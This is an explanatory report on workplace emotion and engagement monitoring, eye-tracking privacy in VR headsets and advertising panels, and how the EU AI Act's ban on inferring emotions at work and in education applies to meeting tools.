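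Most participants liked the tool and wanted something similar for tracking their own moods and goals, but they didn't want any organization to have the data. One, worried about surveillance, said they wouldn't install it unless they alone had access. The software already analyzed the images on the user's computer and stored no video, so the remaining worry was about who could demand the results.

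Kaur and colleagues also see a use for such readings in remote meetings, where a presenter or manager loses most of the visual cues available in person. They would include only people who consent and show only combined results. They cite experiments in which carefully designed feedback about the audience's reactions helped remote communication. This is the managers' best argument, and the workers' objections to individual monitoring mostly don't apply to it.

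### What Americans told Pew

The widest survey of opinion is by the Pew Research Center, which polled 11,004 US adults from 12 to 18 December 2022. Pew asked whether they would "favor or oppose employers' use of facial recognition technology" for three purposes (*Topline questionnaire*, 2023). For one of these, "Analyzing employees' facial expressions", 9% were in favour, 70% were opposed and 20% weren't sure.

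Pew's wording conflates facial recognition with expression analysis. It introduced facial recognition as technology that "can identify someone by scanning their face", which expression analysis doesn't need to do, so some people might have objected to being identified. But the same people favoured using facial recognition to track attendance, by 45% to 35%. Attendance tracking can't work without identifying people, so the strong opposition was evidently to reading expressions.

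It was also stronger than the opposition to any other form of monitoring in the survey. People opposed tracking workers' movements by 61% to 15% and recording exactly what workers do on their computers by 51% to 27%. But they supported monitoring how employees drive on company trips by 43% to 34%, perhaps because bad driving endangers others and is easier to define than a bad facial expression.

Some of the hostility may arise because people expect the software to make mistakes. *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that 73% of respondents thought facial recognition at work would lead to expressions being misread. Pew didn't ask whether people would accept software that read expressions correctly. Only 60% of the respondents had a paid job, and most had little experience to go on, since 62% had heard nothing at all about employers using AI to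 collect and analyze information on how people do their jobs.

People were more hopeful about the effect of AI in general on fairness. Among those who considered racial bias in performance evaluations a problem, 46% expected greater use of AI to reduce it, and 13% expected greater use to make it worse. A worker whose manager consistently overlooks them has some reason to want a second opinion, though these respondents weren't asked about AI that analyzes faces.

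Purpose seems to matter a lot. Quartz's *A majority of Americans would be OK with facial recognition security cameras* reports an earlier Pew survey of 461 adults, in which 54% said it would be acceptable for an employer to install such cameras after a series of thefts, even if the company might also use them to assess performance. The margin of error is about five points, so support may not have reached a majority, but it was still far higher than the 9% for analyzing expressions. A scenario study by Zhang and colleagues, which Roemmich's team cites, similarly found that people were less comfortable with video that detects employees' moods to predict productivity than with the average use of video analysis.

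Opinion may have shifted since 2022, as meeting assistants have spread and more people have seen their own engagement scores. Familiarity could make the scores seem harmless, or it could give people their first concrete reason to object.

### How many workers this affects

These surveys don't show how many workers are affected. A widely quoted industry forecast, which Roemmich and colleagues repeat, was that half of US employers would be using emotion AI to monitor staff wellbeing by 2024, but it covered text and voice as well as cameras. For electronic monitoring of every kind, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction*, had to rely on a 2007 American Management Association survey, which found it in about half of the US companies surveyed.

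Asking workers can undercount this monitoring, because an employer can run recordings it already has through new software without telling anyone. Counting software licences would overcount it, since a company that pays for a meeting assistant may have switched off the engagement scores, or its managers may never look at them.

### Monitoring, stress and performance

Research on electronic monitoring in general has measured its effects, which the interviews and opinion surveys don't do. Siegel and colleagues pooled 70 samples and found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress and −0.10 with job satisfaction. Its correlation with performance was −0.01, effectively zero, although the researchers had predicted a positive one. Monitoring also had a small positive correlation, 0.09, with counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately working slowly or wasting the employer's resources.

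A correlation of 0.11 is small. Suppose that half of all workers are monitored and that stress follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. The gap between the group averages, in standard deviations, is

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) = 0.22 / 0.994 ≈ 0.22

A randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. This is a much smaller effect than the exhaustion some of Roemmich's interviewees described, but an average over many kinds of monitoring can hide much worse cases. Siegel and colleagues found signs that performance targets and feedback make the effects on workers worse. They also think that laboratory studies understate these effects, which is plausible because in one such study students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes.

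*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) also found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and found that it increases stress whatever form it takes. The form does affect how workers feel about it. An earlier draft of the paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), concluded that employers who monitor more openly and less invasively can expect better attitudes from staff.

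Some evidence supports employers. An earlier meta-analysis by Backhaus found a positive link between monitoring and performance, and Siegel and colleagues describe a study in which airline captains saved fuel when they had targets to meet. But the airline was directly measuring the fuel it wanted to save, whereas an engagement score doesn't measure output, and an employee can raise it by nodding more. So there is less reason to expect a performance gain from cameras than from monitoring that counts finished work.

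The stress finding probably carries over better. Pew's respondents disliked expression analysis more than any other kind of monitoring, and workers find it harder to control their faces all day than to keep up a count of calls. A tool like Read AI also combines feedback with something close to a target, since it labels any Read Score below 70 as poor. But a meeting assistant monitors people only during meetings, while much of the field research comes from call centres, where monitoring is constant and work is tightly scripted. An office worker with three calls a day might barely notice a difference.

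Neither meta-analysis gives a separate overall figure for cameras that read faces, so the size of their effect on stress is unknown. An employer could measure it fairly cheaply by introducing the scores in a random half of its teams and, after six months, comparing stress, resignations and finished work between the two halves.

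## Headsets and advertising panels: what eye tracking reveals about consumers

Consumers can refuse a camera more easily than employees can, because they don't risk their jobs by leaving a headset unused or declining to join an advertising panel. But a headset records eyes much more closely than a meeting webcam does, with infrared cameras a few centimetres from the eyes and software that records exactly what was displayed at each moment. An advertising panel usually relies on an ordinary webcam, but the company running it chooses what people look at. Researchers have inferred much more than attention from the kind of data that both can collect.

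### What eyes can give away

*What Does Your Gaze Reveal About You?* (Kröger, Lutz and Müller, 2020) lists many things that eye-tracking data may reveal about a person, including their identity, age, gender, ethnicity, body weight, personality, drug use, health, fears, interests and sexual preferences.

Some inferences from eye tracking need only a picture of the eye. The texture of the iris is distinctive enough to identify someone, and wrinkles around the eye are a clue to age. Others depend on how the eyes move. Alcohol slows saccades, the quick jumps from one point to another, and several illnesses disturb eye movements in characteristic ways. Inferences about interests and addictions depend mostly on what a person looks at. People addicted to alcohol or tobacco tend to look sooner or longer at pictures of the substance than at neutral pictures.

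Deleting the pictures therefore protects information about the iris and wrinkles, but the remaining gaze positions still show how the eyes moved. Combined with a record of the screen, they also show what the person looked at.

Liebling and Preibusch (2014), in *Privacy Considerations for a Pervasive Eye Tracking World*, argue that gaze needs special protection because people have so little control over it. People can disguise their voice or change how they type, but they can't stop their pupils from widening, and controlling where they look all day is exhausting. This weakens the usual American approach to privacy, which relies on notice and choice. The only choice left is whether to turn the tracker on, because once it is on, people can't see what their eyes reveal and mostly couldn't withhold it even if they could see it.

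A list like this can make the inferences sound better established than they are. Kröger and colleagues acknowledge that researchers tested many of the methods only in laboratories, and that the same reaction can have many causes. A pupil may widen because of pain, interest, anger, a noise or a change in the light. They expect companies to do better than academics, because a headset maker has more data and money. That is plausible for common traits, but millions of recordings aren't enough to train software to detect an illness, because the company also needs to know which of its users have it.

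### Identity, schizophrenia and sexual interest

Liebling and Preibusch cite an accuracy of 60% for identifying people from one second of pupil measurements. The figure comes from Bednarik, Kinnunen and colleagues (2005), who tested 12 people as they looked at a still object. A random guess would have been right 8% of the time, so the measurements clearly helped identify people, but picking one person out of 12 is much easier than picking one out of a million. Adding the distance between the eyes, which has nothing to do with gaze, raised the accuracy to 90%.

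Later attempts to identify people by their eye movements did better. In a 2012 contest that Liebling and Preibusch describe, people followed a jumping dot while laboratory trackers recorded their eyes 250 to 1,000 times a second. The best programs were between 58% and almost 98% accurate, depending on the recordings. Identification is probably closer to a working tool than the other inferences are, but a headset can do it without gaze data. Miller and colleagues (2020) identified 95% of 511 people from their head and hand movements in virtual reality, using less than five minutes of training data from each. Withholding gaze data therefore doesn't make users anonymous if the company still shares those movements.

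Weaker clues can also add up to an identity. Liebling and Preibusch point out that knowing someone's gender halves the number of people they could be. Ten such facts, if each is certain and independent of the others, would single out one person in about a thousand (2¹⁰ = 1,024). An uncertain fact is worth much less. If software guesses an evenly split trait correctly 70% of the time, the guess supplies

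1 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.12

of the information in a certain answer. It would take more than 80 independent guesses of that quality to do the work of the ten facts.

A larger experiment supports the claim about schizophrenia. Benson and colleagues (2012) recorded the eye movements of 88 people with schizophrenia and 88 without it as they followed a moving target, held their gaze still and looked freely at pictures. One model separated the two groups perfectly on the recordings used to train it. It was right 87.8% of the time on new recordings, some of which were repeat tests of the same people. Another model reached 98.3% accuracy on all 298 recordings.

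Even 88% accuracy would be remarkable for a few simple viewing tests, and a clinic might find it useful, but it would work badly for screening headset users. If 50 of 10,000 users have schizophrenia and the software is right 88% of the time both for people who have it and for people who don't, the software will flag 44 of the 50 and 1,194 of the other 9,950. Fewer than 4% of the people flagged would have the illness, far too few for a diagnosis. But people flagged would still be about seven times as likely as the average user to have schizophrenia, and an advertiser or an insurer can profit from that difference without being right about any particular person. The 1,194 people wrongly flagged would have no way of knowing why an offer had changed.

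Most evidence on sexual interest concerns groups. Rieger and Savin-Williams (2012) measured the pupils of 325 men and women of various sexual orientations while they viewed erotic material showing men or women. Pupils generally widened more for the sex people said they were attracted to. But the women whose pupils widened substantially for both sexes were most often heterosexual. Software that inferred orientation directly from pupil widening would therefore tend to label heterosexual women as bisexual.

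The experiment also used explicit material chosen to provoke a response. Someone playing a headset game sees ordinary scenes in changing light, which also affects pupil size. Liebling and Preibusch note that people tend to look more at attractive faces of the gender they are drawn to, so gaze direction supports a cruder guess about sexual orientation. Even a crude guess could be dangerous in a country where being gay is a crime.

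### What Apple and Meta share

What an app could learn from eye tracking depends on the data the headset gives it. Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025) states that eye input on the Vision Pro headset is "not shared with apps, websites, or Apple". Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025) describes a more open arrangement for the Quest Pro. Both companies have since published further rules or technical details.

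| | Apple Vision Pro | Meta Quest Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Eye images and measurements | Setup measurements and iris data stay on the headset | The headset deletes images after processing; calibration data stays on it except in crash logs |
| Gaze data that can leave the headset | The approximate region of gaze, when another computer streams the picture | Gaze data for some features, and recent gaze data in crash logs |
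| What ordinary apps receive | The item the user selects | Live gaze direction, with permission |
| What the user agrees to | No gaze permission, since ordinary apps get no gaze data | Turning on eye tracking, then a request from each app |

On the Vision Pro, people select a button by looking at it and tapping their fingers together. The app receives their selection but not what they looked at beforehand. The headset also scans the iris to unlock, and Apple's *Optic ID & Privacy* states that the iris data is encrypted and never leaves the device.

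Apple has since made an exception for streaming, in which a more powerful computer draws the picture and sends it to the headset. That computer can reduce its workload by sending fine detail only where the person is looking, which requires data on roughly where that is. UploadVR's *visionOS 26.4 released with VR foveated streaming, improved spatial audio* calls this the first time Vision Pro developers could learn where a user was looking. But according to NVIDIA's *Foveated Streaming Framework*, the company's streaming software uses this approximate region only to adjust picture quality and doesn't pass it to the game or other application.

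In visionOS 27, Apple opened this arrangement to other streaming companies. In *Opening gaze data to streamer developers?*, an Apple employee who posts as Vision Pro Engineer explains that Apple reviews each company's extension before giving it approximate eye data, and that the extension may use the data only for streaming. In the forum thread *Foveated Streaming with CloudXR using KRVR's native PCVR streaming app*, a developer asked for summaries of eye data, such as how long a user looks at a region, and Apple replied that it restricts eye data to streaming to protect privacy.

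The exception is narrow, and most apps still get no eye-tracking data. But Apple's blanket statement about apps now needs qualifying. With those streaming companies, Apple's protection of users depends partly on review and on a rule about how the data may be used, as Meta's does.

Meta leaves eye tracking off by default and says users can pause it at any time. If users allow an app to use it, the app receives their gaze direction live, so an avatar can make eye contact and a game can respond to a glance. Meta describes the data as an estimate of where the eyes are looking, which doesn't include pupil size. An app that received only this estimate couldn't repeat the pupil experiments, but it could record which objects held someone's attention.

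Meta warns that it doesn't control how outside apps use, store or share gaze data, and advises people to give access only to apps they trust. But its *Developer Data Use Policy* (2026) forbids developers from selling gaze data, using it for advertising, identifying people from it, or using it for profiling that disadvantages people because of traits such as disability or sexual orientation. Developers who break these rules can lose their place in Meta's store.

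Those rules are good and cover much of what Kröger and colleagues fear, but enforcing them is harder. Meta's right to audit developers' computer systems covers "Meta Horizon User Data", such as usernames and profile pictures, while gaze belongs to a separate category, "Device User Data". Meta can still review an app against the whole policy and remove it, but the wording gives it less power to check what happened to gaze data on a developer's own servers.

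Meta's rules for itself are looser. In its policy for virtual-reality products, Meta (2026) says it uses information from them for purposes including measurement and advertising. It lists narrower purposes for gaze: picture quality, interaction with apps, and the avatar's eyes and face. Neither that list nor the eye-tracking notice contains an explicit promise to keep gaze out of advertising, though Meta could add one in a single sentence. The policy does bar eye tracking on children's accounts.

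Consent also gets complicated when people share a headset. If a friend tries on a Quest Pro whose owner has enabled eye tracking, the headset may process the friend's eye data too, unless the friend turns the feature off. Meta tells owners to let others use it only if those people have enabled eye tracking on their own accounts, or if the owner is their legal representative. Few owners seem likely to check this before sharing the headset.

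Apple's approach is the safer of the two for most apps, because a developer can't misuse data it never receives. Samsung's Galaxy XR takes a middle approach, in which apps request either coarse or fine gaze data. All three approaches depend on the maker controlling every route through which an app could get gaze data.

### EyeSpy: gaze without the gaze feed

*EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) showed that it is possible to work out where people are looking without using the headset's gaze feed. Many headsets use foveated rendering, which draws the area a person is looking at in full detail and the rest more coarsely. The headset's workload therefore depends partly on gaze, and *EyeSpy* inferred gaze from the ordinary measurements that apps can read of their own performance.

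Researchers tested 15 people who looked freely around a virtual street for a minute on a Quest Pro headset. The software estimated where each person was looking about once a second, with average errors of 4.4° horizontally and 2.9° vertically. For each person, the researchers tuned the software on the other participants, so it didn't need samples of that person's real gaze beforehand. Participants noticed no significant difference in picture quality. Results on a second headset, the Varjo XR-4, were similar.

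For an object that appears two metres away, those errors come to about 15 cm horizontally and 10 cm vertically. That would often be accurate enough to tell which of two posters a metre apart someone was looking at. But the errors varied widely, so any single estimate could be far off, and an app would do better to count many glances than to rely on one.

One estimate a second is far too slow to identify people as in the 2012 contest, whose trackers took at least 250 readings in that time. It also misses the fine movements that Benson and colleagues measured. The realistic danger is that gaze data will reveal people's interests. Maynard and colleagues describe an app that shows messages about debt relief, detects which users linger on them and targets those users with financial advertising. They didn't try to infer any such interest themselves, so the example is a prediction.

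The test also used the Quest Pro, where the leak matters less. Maynard and colleagues report that a Quest Pro app needs the user's consent before it can use foveated rendering, whereas a Vision Pro app doesn't. They call the Vision Pro the clearest case of a headset that withholds gaze data from apps but still lets them measure performance, but they didn't test it. It may have the same leak, or its design may prevent it.

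The team found two partial defences. Weakening the foveated rendering to a tenth of its normal strength raised the attack's errors to 9.3° and 7.6° for the one person who tried it, but sacrificed the computing savings that the feature exists to provide. The team also built a detector that recognized the attack almost perfectly, though they expect an attacker who knew about it to find ways round it. Adding random noise to the gaze feed wouldn't help, because the leak bypasses the feed. The researchers told both manufacturers, but Meta didn't reply. Varjo replied that the problem fell outside its security concerns, since it sells to businesses and researchers who know that the headset tracks their eyes.

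### What people in the United States and Germany mind most

Most people have never used a headset that tracks their eyes, so their opinions depend heavily on what a survey tells them. For *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025), Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues asked 504 people in the United States and 511 in Germany about augmented-reality glasses, which overlay digital images on the real world, and about phones with similar features. They described a personal assistant app that could determine one of 11 things about the user, from alertness to sexual preference. They also varied who would receive the data, how long the app would store it and whether the use sounded helpful. People answered on a scale from "very uncomfortable" to "very comfortable".

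Respondents were least comfortable with an app that could work out their sexual preference or identity, and more comfortable with one that detected stress or tiredness. For most of the 11, average comfort rarely reached neutral. Comfort did not differ detectably between glasses and phones, perhaps because so few respondents had owned the glasses.

The purpose had a consistent effect. People felt better about an app that noticed a heart condition and suggested a doctor than about one that told their insurer and employer. They were also less comfortable when friends, work contacts, the app company's employees or the public could see the data than when it stayed on the device. Sending it to the app's cloud made a significant difference only for sexual preference. But in the on-device version, the researchers didn't mention sharing, so respondents had to assume there was none.

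People were no less comfortable with their data being stored for a month than for a day, but keeping it indefinitely made them less comfortable about five of the 11 inferences, including those about depression, body mass index and location.

Germans were more concerned than Americans about most of the inferences. However, the American sample was representative by age, sex and ethnicity, with an average age of 44, while the German sample was not representative and had an average age of 30. Bozkir and colleagues adjusted for age, but people who take online surveys in the two countries may differ in other ways. The gap disappeared for work or study activity and for stress when the researchers looked at country alone.

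A smaller preliminary survey described a supposedly beneficial use for each inference. For gender, the use was an app that suggested products the user might like. Even with this friendlier wording, people's ratings of the gender scenarios leaned towards harmful in both countries. That result should concern advertisers, although the survey offered no payment for the data, and advertising panels rely on payment to recruit people.

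### Panels that film people watching advertisements

Tech Policy Press' *Where You Look Is Personal* lists advertising among the uses of headset eye tracking that interest companies. Advertisers already do something similar with cheaper equipment. Firms such as Realeyes and Affectiva have tested advertisements on online volunteers who turn on their webcams while they watch. TVision puts cameras on the televisions of people who agree to it, to record who is in the room and whether they are looking at the screen.

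These panels have better evidence behind them than most meeting scores do. McDuff, El Kaliouby and colleagues (2015) collected more than 12,000 webcam recordings of 1,223 people watching 170 advertisements. Most faces showed little at any given moment, but the combined reactions were informative. The software would have correctly ranked an advertisement that viewers liked above one they didn't about 85% of the time. The figure was 78% for ranking an advertisement that made people more likely to buy the product above one that didn't.

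Combining many people's readings explains much of this, as it does for a single attention figure for a whole meeting. Each advertisement had about 70 recordings, and the random error in an average of 70 readings is roughly an eighth of the error in one (1/√70 ≈ 0.12). The research company could therefore discard the individual readings once it had the average.

That is the best part of the industry's case. The industry can also argue that people opt in, are paid and can leave. Measuring a few thousand willing viewers can spare everyone else from being measured, and an advertiser who learns that nobody looks at a banner may stop paying for it. A panel member is in a stronger position than the call-centre worker whose colleague left over a camera consent form. The EU's ban on inferring emotions similarly covers workplaces and schools but not ordinary customers.

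### Rewards for keeping your eyes on the screen

Some services have rewarded viewers for watching advertisements and used a camera to check that they watched. In 2019, Stacy Spikes, a co-founder of the cinema subscription service MoviePass, introduced PreShow, an app that offered a free cinema ticket for watching 15 to 20 minutes of promotional video. The app monitored viewers through the phone's camera and paused the video if they looked away. When Spikes announced the relaunch of MoviePass in 2022, the plans included a similar way to earn credits towards tickets.

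Viewers in a research panel get paid even if they get bored and look away, and their boredom is useful information for the advertiser. In a scheme like PreShow, looking away delays the reward. The camera enforces attention, so viewers give up some of their freedom to ignore the advertisement. Many people would happily accept that in return for a cinema ticket. Viewers of free television have always had to put up with advertisements too, but those kept playing when someone left the room.

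An enforcement camera can collect less than a research panel. The app needs to detect only whether someone is watching, and the phone could do that and delete the picture at once. But the app's errors affect some people more than others. A viewer with nystagmus, whose eyes move constantly, might face repeated pauses and take longer to earn the same ticket.

### Whether opting in covers the inferences

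Someone who agrees to let a webcam check whether they like a car advertisement hasn't obviously agreed to an assessment of their health. Abdrabou, Ozdel and colleagues (2025) add in *From Gaze to Data* that people may consent once and later forget that a website is still tracking their gaze, and may not know how much their gaze can reveal. People are much less likely to forget a camera that a panel turns on for a ten-minute test than one on the family television.

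The privacy risk to panelists depends on what a company can realistically infer about them. Identification adds little risk, since a company that pays its panelists already knows who they are. Detecting schizophrenia the way Benson and colleagues did would be very difficult with a webcam whose error is about four degrees. Webcam video can still reveal some health information, though. Vedernikov and colleagues recovered people's pulse from webcam recordings, and a company that keeps its videos could do the same.

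Interests are the serious problem, because advertising research is designed to measure them. Researchers who study addiction show people pictures of alcohol or tobacco beside neutral pictures and compare how long they look at each. A panel that tests beer advertisements beside advertisements for washing powder collects much the same kind of data, though less precisely. The company may never analyze the data as addiction researchers do, but a person who agreed to help improve a beer advertisement would reasonably object if it did, and would probably object more if it sold the result.

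The company could ask for consent to each kind of inference, as Bozkir and colleagues recommend for augmented reality. A panel could promise to measure reactions to the advertisement, report only averages and infer nothing about health, sexuality or addiction. An honest company would give up little by promising this, since it sells judgments about advertisements. Some panels may already make such promises, but members have to trust them unless an outsider can inspect what happens to the recordings.

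Paying viewers makes the exchange fairer, but it doesn't make their consent better informed. A small fee also matters more to people who need the money, so someone who is short of cash may accept a camera they dislike. That is true of a lot of paid work and isn't a reason to ban panels, but it is unwise to treat sign-up figures as proof that people don't mind. Bozkir and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which people agreed to share eye-tracking data only for research or when a government health agency co-owned it, conditions that would exclude advertisers.

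Companies also pay only the person who signed up. A camera on a television can film a visiting friend or a child who walks past, and a laptop camera can film a flatmate. A company can reduce this by ignoring unknown faces, but to identify them it must first compare each face with those of the people who agreed, which may require facial recognition of the household.

Unlike employees, members can readily leave, but leaving only stops new recordings. If the company has kept the old ones, it can analyze them again with better software, and former members can't change how their eyes move as they would change a stolen password. A company that deletes each recording after measuring the reaction avoids most of this problem, though it can't then use the footage to train its next model.

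## The European Union's ban on inferring emotions at work

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer may not use AI to judge its staff's mood from video of a meeting, though a research company may film paid volunteers and estimate how much they enjoyed an advertisement.

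The article is a single sentence. Most of the detail about meetings comes from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which appeared two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

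### The conditions and the reasons

The ban applies when four conditions hold at once:

- Someone sells the system, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it. Both the software company and the employer can therefore break the law.
- The system infers an emotion from biometric data. In the AI Act, this includes data from faces, voices, eye movements, heartbeats and typing rhythm, but not the words in a transcript.
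- The person is at work or in education. The Commission includes video calls, contractors, volunteers, and people applying for a job or a course.
- The purpose is neither medical nor safety-related.

The Commission's examples include several pairs of uses that look much alike.

| Outside the ban | Inside the ban |
|---|---|
| A call centre analyzes customers' voices for anger | A call centre analyzes its own agents' faces and voices for anger |
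| A university tracks students' gaze in an online exam | The same software also detects whether they are anxious |
| A broadcaster counts how often its newsreaders smile | An employer's software infers from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy |
| Software infers emotion from what someone writes | Software infers emotion from how someone types |
| A person chooses a language app that reads emotions | A school requires its students to use that app |

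Two more banned uses closely resemble engagement tools. One is software that infers a team's emotional tone from the audio and video of its hybrid calls, even if the aim is to prevent conflict. The other is emotion recognition that a school or university uses to infer students' interest and attention.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban. The European Parliament added it in its amendments of June 2023, according to *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a post on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer. The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by the weak science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the same person may express an emotion differently on another day. It also cites the risk that these systems can discriminate and intrude on people's rights, and the power that employers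 and schools have over the people whose emotions they would be reading.

Better software would weaken only some of these reasons, and the ban applies however accurate the software is. A company that could prove its detector was right 99% of the time still couldn't sell it to employers for reading their staff's moods. Daniel Leufer similarly argued in the dispute over Zoom that emotion analysis would have no place in meetings even if it worked. The ban also has no exception for employees who consent.

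### Medical and safety uses

The Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. A therapeutic system must be a medical device with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't count. The employer must also have an explicit need, consider less intrusive methods, and use the data for no other purpose.

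An employer therefore can't measure boredom among office staff, but could measure it in someone who operates a dangerous machine, as long as the readings aren't used in performance reviews. The medical exception also covers tools that help autistic employees or make work more accessible to blind or deaf people.

Fatigue doesn't need an exception, because the Act treats it as a physical state and not an emotion. The production supervisor who told Roemmich and colleagues that she saw value in detecting fatigue around machinery could have such a system. But half-closed eyes may mean that someone is tired or bored, and the ban covers software that reports "bored" but not software that reports "drowsy". Stress has both physical and mental symptoms. The Commission prohibits general stress monitoring at work, which Wolters Kluwer takes as a sign that the Commission regards stress as an emotion.

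### Minutes off screen, "low engagement" and "bored"

Suppose an employer in the EU is choosing between three meeting assistants that could all run on the same webcam footage. The first reports how many minutes each employee spent looking away from the screen, the second gives some employees a "low engagement" grade, and the third labels them "bored".

Counting the minutes someone looks away from the screen is probably outside the ban because, like gaze tracking in an exam, it records where their eyes point without inferring a feeling. The Act's definition of emotion recognition excludes "the mere detection of readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements" unless the system uses them to infer emotions. The ban therefore applies if the assistant converts the minutes into a boredom rating, but probably not if a manager sees "14 minutes" and decides that the employee was bored, since the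 manager made the inference rather than the software.

Wolters Kluwer reports that EPIC, the privacy group that complained about HireVue, warned the Dutch data protection authority about the distinction between detecting visible expressions and inferring states of mind. A company might claim that its product only does the first when it actually does the second. But even a product that only counts how often employees look away could harm someone who looks away to think, because managers can draw the wrong conclusion on their own.

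The count of minutes off screen may still fall under the Act's second tier of rules, for "high-risk" systems, which must meet requirements such as human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include in this tier AI that monitors or evaluates workers' behaviour, such as their patterns of interaction with colleagues. The tool would presumably be included if the count went to a manager. The draft would exclude it if only the employee saw the count and the tool was meant to help them rather than press for more output.

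A "low engagement" grade is harder to classify because it depends on the data used. The ban doesn't cover a grade based only on a transcript, which involves no biometric data, but it probably covers one based on facial expressions. The law firm Bird & Bird's *AI & the Workplace* lists monitoring employees' expressions in meetings to assess engagement as a prohibited practice. The European Commission mentions monitoring learners' "attention or engagement" as a use of emotion recognition, and it rules out using the technology to assess employees' motivation.

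A seller could reply that engagement means participation, and that speaking and nodding are visible behaviour. That defence would be good for a product that counts how often people speak, but weaker for one whose grade is also meant to measure interest. The Commission warns against evading the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude", and it might well say the same about "engagement".

The ban may or may not cover a grade based only on head angles, like the Vonage score. That depends partly on whether attention counts as an emotion. The Commission's example about students' attention doesn't resolve this, because it concerns a system that is already "an emotion recognition AI system". Wolters Kluwer considers attentiveness, focus and boredom all relevant to the ban. The Commission's 2026 draft says that detecting when a driver "loses focus" isn't emotion recognition, but the phrase there refers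 to drowsiness and sudden illness, not daydreaming.

The "bored" label is the easiest to judge. The Act doesn't name boredom in its list of emotions, but the list is not exhaustive. The 2025 guidelines prohibit measuring employees' boredom outside dangerous work. The European Commission also includes "bored" among the emotions a smart watch might detect. The draft adds that a watch still performs emotion recognition if it shows the result only to its wearer.

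A company could therefore take a product outside the ban by removing the word "bored" and showing the underlying number of minutes instead. That would be an improvement, because a manager could more easily see how little the number means. But the camera would still record the employee just as much.

### Averages for a whole room

An average for the whole audience avoids many problems with individual scores, but the ban may still apply. The European Commission says that a system measuring the general noise and mood of a crowd is outside the ban, because it doesn't infer any particular person's emotions. However, its 2026 draft classifies some systems that judge an audience's mood as emotion recognition, for example cameras that screen individual concertgoers.

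The Engage AI classroom system also analyzes each face before it combines the results. If the concert example is a reliable guide, a European university could show a lecturer what share of the class looked drowsy, because drowsiness is a physical state, but not what share looked happy. Kaur and colleagues suggest giving presenters feedback based on consent and combined results, which would probably be illegal at work too.

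This seems too strict for a large audience whose individual readings nobody sees. The argument for it is that the system still has to infer each person's emotion, and an employer that has the individual readings might later look at them.

### Intentions, training and side functions

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on privacy law, concludes that intentions seem to fall outside the ban. The Dutch authority includes them, and the Commission's guidelines use both words. The think tank gives the example of software that detects an employee's intention to resign from their face during video calls. Employees would probably fear that prediction more than being labelled as bored, so it would be strange for the law to ban only the label.

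The Commission also allows call centres to use emotion recognition for personal training, if the results don't go to human resources staff and can't affect the employee's assessment or promotion. The Act has no such exception, so a court could reject the Commission's. Many coaching tools wouldn't meet the conditions. The coaching that one teacher described to Roemmich and colleagues wouldn't qualify, because rehiring could depend on it. A tool that lets an administrator give managers access to its reports would also have trouble qualifying.

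Most customers buy meeting assistants for the notes, and the Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers a transcription tool that can also infer emotions. The Commission's exam example suggests that it does, since gaze software falls under the ban once the university also uses it to detect emotions. An employer that turns on a meeting assistant's emotion scores is evidently also using it to detect emotions.

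How the ban applies to sellers is less clear. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that it may apply to the sale of any product capable of inferring emotions. If so, a company couldn't protect itself by shipping the feature switched off and letting employers turn it on. Leaving video out of the scores, as Read AI does in the EU and UK, is safer, provided that the "verbal cues" it still uses are words and not tone of voice, which is also biometric data.

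The meaning of "biometric data" could matter more than any of these points. In EU data protection law, the term covers only data that can identify someone uniquely. The AI Act leaves out that requirement, and the Commission relies on the Act's broader definition. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that, under the Act's preamble, the term should be interpreted in the light of data protection law. If a court required that the data be able to identify someone uniquely, software that reads expressions without identifying people might escape the ban. That would exempt a large share of the systems the ban was written for, which is a good reason for a court to reject that interpretation.

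### Why customers fall outside

The imbalance of power that justifies the ban is mostly absent between companies and their customers, who can usually hang up or shop elsewhere. The European Commission therefore leaves customers outside the ban, even when a company uses their emotions to target advertising. Reading their emotions from biometric data still counts as high-risk, and the Act's separate bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation may apply.

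On a sales call, the software may analyze the customer's face but not the salesperson's, because the salesperson is at work. The Commission says that companies must ensure no employees are tracked, but the Future of Privacy Forum complains that the Commission discusses this problem only superficially. The Commission is more lenient where software picks up employees incidentally, such as when a camera system that looks for aggression in a stadium also captures security guards.

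Business customers are harder still to classify. A purchasing manager who joins a supplier's video call is a customer, but is also at work, because the Commission's definition of a workplace includes any virtual space where people carry out tasks for their employer. The supplier has no power over the manager's job, so the main reason for the ban doesn't apply. But the recording might reach the manager's employer, which does have that power. The guidelines don't address this situation, although it must arise on many sales calls.

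### The delay to the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act a few days earlier. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include emotion recognition and monitoring workers, now apply from 2 December 2027.

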